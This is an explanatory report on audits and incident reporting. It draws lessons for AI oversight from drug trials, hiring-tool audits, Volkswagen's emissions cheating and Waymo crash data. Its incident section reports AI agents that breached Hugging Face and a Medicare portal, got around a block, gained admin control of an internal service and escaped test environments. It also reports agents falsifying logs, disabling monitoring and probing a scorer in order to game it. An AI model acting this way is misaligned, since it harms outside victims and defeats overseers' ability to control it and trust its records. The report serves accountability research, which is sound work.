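| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
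| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Readers should therefore look at the numbers in a sponsored study, or in a system card, before accepting its conclusions.

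On standard quality checks, though, the sponsored studies looked no worse. They assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards about as well, and they were better at blinding, or keeping people in the study from knowing who receives which treatment. These checks mostly cover how researchers carried out a study, and a company can influence the result before or after that stage. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawless and still not show whether a competitor's drug is better.

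Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce favourable results without bias. To address this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials in which different funders had tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals. Drug Discovery News reports that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker but in only one of three others. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the example is weak evidence on its own, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 trials. She found that unpublished trials were an important part of the explanation and that pre-registration may help.

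Checks on how a developer ran its test of the support agent would likewise miss the problem with using only polite messages. Comparing a new model mainly with the company's earlier models, as Anthropic does in parts of its cards, is also like testing a drug against another from the same manufacturer.

However, the size of the bias in drug trials is not a reliable guide to its size in AI safety tests, where it could be larger. A drug company usually wants to find an effect, and careless work can hide one, so the company has a reason to run its trials well. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities is usually happier to find nothing, and careless testing makes that result more likely. The closest medical comparison is research on harms, but the Cochrane review had only four papers on this, and its confidence interval was too wide to show whether sponsorship matters.

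### New York's compulsory hiring audits

The Gujarat reforms made auditors more honest but did not get more plants to submit audits. Each year, around 30% of plants in the new system filed no audit, and those plants usually claimed that the rule did not apply to them. New York City has had a similar problem with audits of the software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the rates. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio is 0.75. Employers must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

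In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight could therefore decide that it needs no audit. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such software, has decided that its software falls outside the law or is breaking the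 law. *Null Compliance* therefore treats a missing audit as a null result, not as evidence of a violation.

A later official review suggests that the published audits were not reliable evidence of compliance either. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

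AI audit rules could have the same weakness. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, excuses developers that fail to find a suitable evaluator, and each developer knows best how hard it looked. Lawmakers could require every company to file either an audit report or a signed statement explaining why it needs no audit. A missing filing would then be a clear violation, and officials could check a sample of the statements.

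Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so people would notice if one of them never published a required audit. They would be much less likely to notice a missing audit of a model that the company used only in-house and had never announced.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen passed its emissions tests without needing a lenient auditor. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008 might be affected.

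If another laboratory had repeated the official test, it would have got the same reassuring result. The problem came to light because outsiders measured the cars' emissions in actual use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes the 2014 study, by researchers at West Virginia University working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation. They found raised emissions in both older and newer models, which used different systems to clean the exhaust.

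The university researchers could show that the official results were misleading, but not that Volkswagen had cheated. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted what it had done after the two agencies investigated and demanded an explanation. A week after issuing its formal notice in September 2015, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

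AI models can also recognise some tests. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Its developer could then honestly deny cheating and still be wrong about how the model behaves.

It is also harder for outside researchers to test an AI model in real use than a car. They can fit instruments to a car and drive it themselves. They can pay to use a chatbot too, but they cannot see how it behaves with millions of other customers, and they cannot use an unreleased model. Having an embedded assessor read the developer's records may be the closest equivalent to a road test, provided that the assessor can publish the results.

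### Paying AI auditors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

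Duflo and colleagues give the example of Enron, an American company that collapsed in the early 2000s after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. They suggest that auditors with few competitors may have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that this has not been enough to keep American auditing reliably honest without oversight.

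A common fund is one of several ways to pay for audits:

| Payment model | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Audited company | Audited company | Auditor may fear losing the next contract |
| No fee | Usually the audited company, by granting access | Donors | Donations are unpredictable, and the company can withdraw access |
| Government institute | Government, often with the company's agreement | Taxpayers | Depends on politics and public budgets |
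| Common fund | The fund | Companies together | Companies may influence the fund |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | Audited company, at a fixed price | Needs many auditors who can do the same job |

A common fund would separate assessors from the companies they assess more thoroughly than a normal contract does, but it would not remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them, and others may hope to work for one later. They also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the first money, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who appoints its managers.

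The fund would also cover only how assessors are chosen and paid. Duflo and colleagues have weak evidence on the separate effects of the Gujarat package's parts, and it concerns the other two, back-checks and the accuracy bonus. To get similar results, a fund should probably pay for surprise back-checks as well.

Finding enough assessors may be harder than finding the money. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed, and 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year. But only a few organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and they specialise, so choosing at random between SecureBio and METR to test a model's knowledge of viruses would make little sense. Strict rotation would soon bring back the same assessors, or replace people who had just learned how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than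 a year where they need time to learn about a client.

Better pay might attract more evaluators. The new system in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, which probably explains much of their interest. But those auditors were already qualified, and new AI evaluators would need time to learn the necessary skills. Until there are more of them, it may be more practical to re-test randomly chosen claims than to choose evaluators at random. A developer that did not know which claims would be re-tested would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

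## Violations that come to light as incidents

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars on the road, but the first outsider to notice a violation involving AI may be its victim. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an unknown AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports, OpenAI said that its own models, which had been taking a hacking test, were responsible.

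An incident here is a violation that escapes the planned test or happens in real use. A single incident, like a successful attack in a prize competition, can disprove a claim that something never happens, but it shows very little about how often that thing happens.

Incidents differ in which safety claims they disprove. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the attack mainly counts against OpenAI's belief that it could safely test such agents in an isolated environment. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, using the set-up from its coding product reduced the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI designed those experiments after the attack and ran them itself, so someone else should repeat them.

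### Who noticed, and when

The table gives the main dates for five cases from 2026. The first two happened inside OpenAI, before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents swap messages and reach the internet during training | May | An OpenAI team | Around 26 May | August |
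| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software service | From 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June | 5 July, for the full takeover | August |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, while reviewing old runs | About 11 August | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
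| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |

Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests that had been set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express reported a similar case at Google in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta has also said that its systems got into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

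It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI "knew" about the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. More than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to the same hacking test, ExploitGym. The staff on call advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 5 July, after the internal service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

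OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the message board was, and accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an outside assessor who had read the June alert would have had good evidence that the test environment was leaking.

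The Medicare case involved two delays. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and read non-public files, though apparently no patient records. According to the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the breach went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for another 30 before emailing the Australian agency that runs the portal. OpenAI attributes the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A reporting rule could shorten that delay but not the first, which better monitoring would shorten.

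The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that the agency checked once a day for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament, reports that the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for another nine days. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, covered the public announcement on 24 September.

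In the meantime, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Letting a victim fix a weakness before it becomes public makes sense for security, but the rule also creates a selection effect, because the first cases to appear are those that did least harm to outsiders.

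### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own inquiry was under way. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices over three visits. They describe the investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

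METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI suggested one of them, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how well it had investigated or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could state whether anything important was missing. METR reported that nothing important was missing except where noted in the text.

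The evidence improved between visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Other auditors could use this check to test whether a log is complete without relying on the company's word.

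One person would need more than 30 working years to read the transcripts even if each contained only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and many were several times longer. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These AI readers made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR cannot rule out that Sol lied in some of its analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the broad counts are more trustworthy than the descriptions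 of individual agents.

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Its report also differs from OpenAI's in two ways that matter to anyone relying on tests.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A developer could hide the answers better if agents were only trying to get them, but if they were trying to fool the scorer, the same problem could arise in any test scored by software.

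METR and OpenAI also differ on whether agents altered the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may mean different logs, but METR believed it was working from the real ones. The altered entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it would have been less likely to notice careful tampering, and every count of violations depends on accurate logs.

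METR admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the American transport safety board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Such access would help most with the questions METR had to leave out.

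### What California alleges

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, and no court has ruled on them.

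OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face and that it missed earlier signs. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that the company itself called the attack a "warning shot". California still has to prove that OpenAI misled people and broke the law, since these admissions establish neither.

The state and OpenAI also describe the discovery differently. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and that the two companies made the connection the next day. The technical report's version reflects better on OpenAI's monitoring, but even in that version, the alert came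 six days after the attack had ended, and agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered it.

The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office describes the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which makes the cases sound more alike than anyone has shown. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. The state may therefore not know how many were serious.

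OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has identified. His statement, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), lists what the company has done since July, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports, but does not address the number 80. METR's report supports his claim of openness, but it doesn't help much against the central allegation, because METR had agreed not to examine the safeguards.

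He is right that other companies have had incidents, but California may act against them too. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from unlawful conduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

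### Why counts cannot rank developers

Comparing OpenAI's 80 incidents with the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached does not show that Anthropic is much safer, even if all the numbers are correct.

The number of runs in which a violation could have occurred is mostly unknown. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that, according to Information Age, covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the 80 cases came from that review, but if they all came from a billion runs, the rate would be one in 12.5 million. Nobody has published a comparable number of runs for Anthropic or Google.

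Even the number of runs would be a poor measure of exposure, because some tasks are far more likely to cause trouble than others. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A developer that checked its tasks more carefully could have far fewer incidents with the same model.

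Companies also have to decide what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident, or 700 if each agent counts separately. It could also be three, one for each company involved, because the agents used an account at a second company and broke into a customer's application at a third. An agent that leaves its test environment and does nothing else might count as a loss of control at one company and go unrecorded at another. It is also unclear whose record should include the violations that AISI saw when it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the open internet.

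Finally, a developer that monitors its agents more closely finds more of their incidents. Suppose developer A runs its agents two billion times, has 100 incidents and detects 80 of them. Developer B runs its agents 100 million times, has 30 incidents and detects three. A reports 80 and B reports three, but B's agents have incidents six times as often per run. Ranking the two by reported incidents would reward B for its poor monitoring and give A a reason to stop looking.

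Agents may also interfere with monitoring. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, any count of violations from the monitoring could be too low, and the company might not know by how much.

Incident reports can still show what can go wrong and whether a company fixes it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders, to find out how training produced the behaviour. Readers would learn more from those records and investigations than from a ranking of companies.

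### What developers must report

Most of these disclosures were voluntary. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting, and the voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
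|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Broadly the same kinds of incident as in California | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or basic rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
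| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The American triggers are narrow. The Medicare breach injured nobody and apparently involved no deception of OpenAI, so it probably would not have qualified in California. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the agents tried to falsify their own records, though they did so to fool a scoring program. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer and whether it makes a catastrophe more likely. The European code is broader, since it covers serious cyberattacks that involve a model even if nobody gets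 hurt.

If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have missed the deadlines in both states, because it took 30 days to give notice after discovering the breach. The 54 days before discovery would not have counted, since the deadlines run from when the developer finds out. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still leave victims uninformed for months.

The reports also go to officials, not customers. California will publish only a yearly summary that does not identify the companies, so a shop choosing between two AI agents could not use it to compare their makers. Officials will see more, but none of these rules requires a developer to state how many runs it monitored or what share of violations its monitoring would catch. Without those figures, officials will also find it hard to turn a list of incidents into a rate.

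## Driverless cars and records with miles and a baseline

For some driverless taxis, anyone can use incident reports to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive in several American cities, and federal rules require it to report crashes. Its crash rate can then be compared with that of human drivers in the same cities.

### How Waymo calculates its crash rates

Waymo's public data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from the reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, groups them by severity, and divides each group's total by the miles driven.

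The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile, so a plain city average could make Waymo look worse than it is. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It makes no such correction to the rates for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries.

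| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account only for chance in Waymo's own count, and mistakes in the benchmark could affect the result more. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%.

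In September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That is the difference between 1,024 and 183, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction it would be about 510, so "at least" is too strong. Waymo is more careful on the data hub, where it accepts that its cars can't be compared perfectly with human drivers.

Waymo updates the hub faster than journals can review the results. The latest peer-reviewed paper in the series, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives its main result as 79% fewer injury crashes.

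Time of day could also distort the comparison, because human drivers crash far more often late at night. Waymo researchers studied this in *Do time of day and day of week matter…* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), using 127 million miles of driving. They found that Waymo's cars drove more than average at dangerous hours and in dangerous places. People driving at the same times and places would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

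### What outsiders have checked

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, and have submitted it to a journal.

At the time, companies had to report even trivial contact, while people rarely call the police about a light bump. So the researchers read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. Of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos, they judged that 25 were serious enough to report and 39 might have been.

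The human rate was 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Counting all 372 Waymo crashes gives a rate of about 7.4, or 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear cases gives about 0.5, or 88% lower. The researchers counted the 25 clear cases and the 39 doubtful ones, which gave a rate of 1.28, or 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). This is a sensible choice, but a reader told only that Waymo had "fewer crashes" could not know how much the result depended on which crashes were counted.

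They also found 81% fewer injury crashes (68% to 89%). Driving skill doesn't explain all of this difference, because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could get hurt. Empty cars do reduce injuries per mile, but having more cars on the road could cancel out the benefit.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. IIHS used the wider urban area, did not give busy districts extra weight and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo has good reasons for its adjustments, but IIHS made fewer assumptions that could favour the company. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is still 76% lower than that of human drivers in the IIHS data, compared with 90% lower on Waymo's hub. Both comparisons show a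 lower rate for Waymo, and that agreement is more convincing than either percentage.

Insurance claims provide another check, one that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which crash reports to count. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims involving human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

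But Waymo describes the study as a collaboration with Swiss Re. An earlier Swiss Re study, covering 3.8 million miles, has six authors, including Gode, Chen and Victor, who are all listed with Waymo addresses in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023).

| Study | Who wrote it | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
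| Waymo's hub and papers | Waymo | Its reports to NHTSA, with some police reports | Waymo | Police and traffic records |
| IIHS | IIHS | Waymo's reports to NHTSA | Waymo | Police and traffic records |
| Swiss Re | Swiss Re with Waymo | Insurance claims | Waymo | Insurance claims |

All three kinds of study rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage. A small error in those figures would barely change the results. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in the IIHS study would fall from 68% to about 65%. The larger problem is that other driverless car companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so nobody can do the same calculation for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types at every company that reports to NHTSA, but this method cannot show how often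 any of them crashes.

### Tesla's baseline

Most Teslas have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. For years, Tesla published the average distance between crashes when its Autopilot system was on, alongside the average for American drivers. Autopilot appeared many times safer, but critics objected that the two figures measured different things.

People used Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million on other roads, and drive 30% of their miles on highways. Their average is 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system that makes no difference to safety, but drives 90% of its miles on highways, would average 1.2 and so seem to halve the risk.

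Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national average included less severe crashes reported to the police. In Waymo's human benchmark, the driver's own airbags deployed in 1.06 crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS study. The two samples differ, but they suggest that mixing the definitions could make a car look about four times as safe as it is.

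Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars have better safety features. Swiss Re accounted for car age by also comparing Waymo with recent models. Waymo's advantage barely shrank, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

In late 2025, Tesla published figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that separated highways from other roads and included a comparison with Teslas that people drove themselves. These changes address part of the criticism. But the figures measure the driver and the software together, since a supervising driver can prevent a crash by taking the wheel. They don't show how the software would perform alone, which Waymo's record does show for its cars.

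### What Cruise left out

Compulsory reports are useful only if companies complete them honestly. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the regulator later fined the company $1.5 million.

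Cruise reported the crash, so a simple count would have been correct, but its description was misleading because it omitted what the car did after the first impact. Such omissions are a problem for studies like the one by Teoh and colleagues, who judged severity from companies' descriptions. Companies had redacted nearly all of these descriptions at least in part, and some entirely. Regulators could check a random sample of descriptions against the cars' recordings, much as Gujarat's back-checks tested auditors' readings.

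Cruise's record is also a reason not to generalize from Waymo to all driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise crashed much more often. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise.

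### School buses in Austin

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Austin school district in Texas has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars between August 2025 and mid-January 2026. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22.

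Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but there were five more violations by 20 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and Waymo issued a formal recall. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school travel times, and the company refused.

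Waymo responded that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers, and that their behaviour around buses had improved. The crash figure may well be right, but it doesn't address the complaint, because an excellent average can hide a repeated failure in one rare situation. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash data. Even if one of the 24 violations had seriously injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen from about three serious crashes to four, and its reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

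The 24 violations do not show that Waymo was worse than human drivers around buses, either, because neither the district nor Waymo seems to have published Waymo's share of the traffic passing stopped buses. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations in all, so Waymo received about 0.3% of them. Its violation rate would be more than three times the average if it made up 0.1% of that traffic, but about a third of the average if it made up 1%.

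District police instead compared Waymo with people who had received one violation, about 98% of whom did not receive a second that semester. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet drives far more than any one person. But the cars share software, so a successful fix should reach all of them at once, and several attempted fixes had not stopped the violations.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The finding shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it does not prove that their rate went up, because Waymo drove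 about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could publish how many conversations or agent runs they handle each month, for each product and version, and how many they monitor. Waymo also lists the NHTSA report numbers behind its totals, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted. An AI company could likewise list the incidents behind its totals, even if it had to keep some details confidential.

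NHTSA made companies report minor contact as well as serious crashes, so researchers could apply their own definition of which crashes to count. They cannot do the same for general AI models because reporting laws mostly cover severe harm. A clear yes-or-no trigger, comparable to an airbag deploying, would also help. One example is an AI agent connecting to a computer outside its test network.

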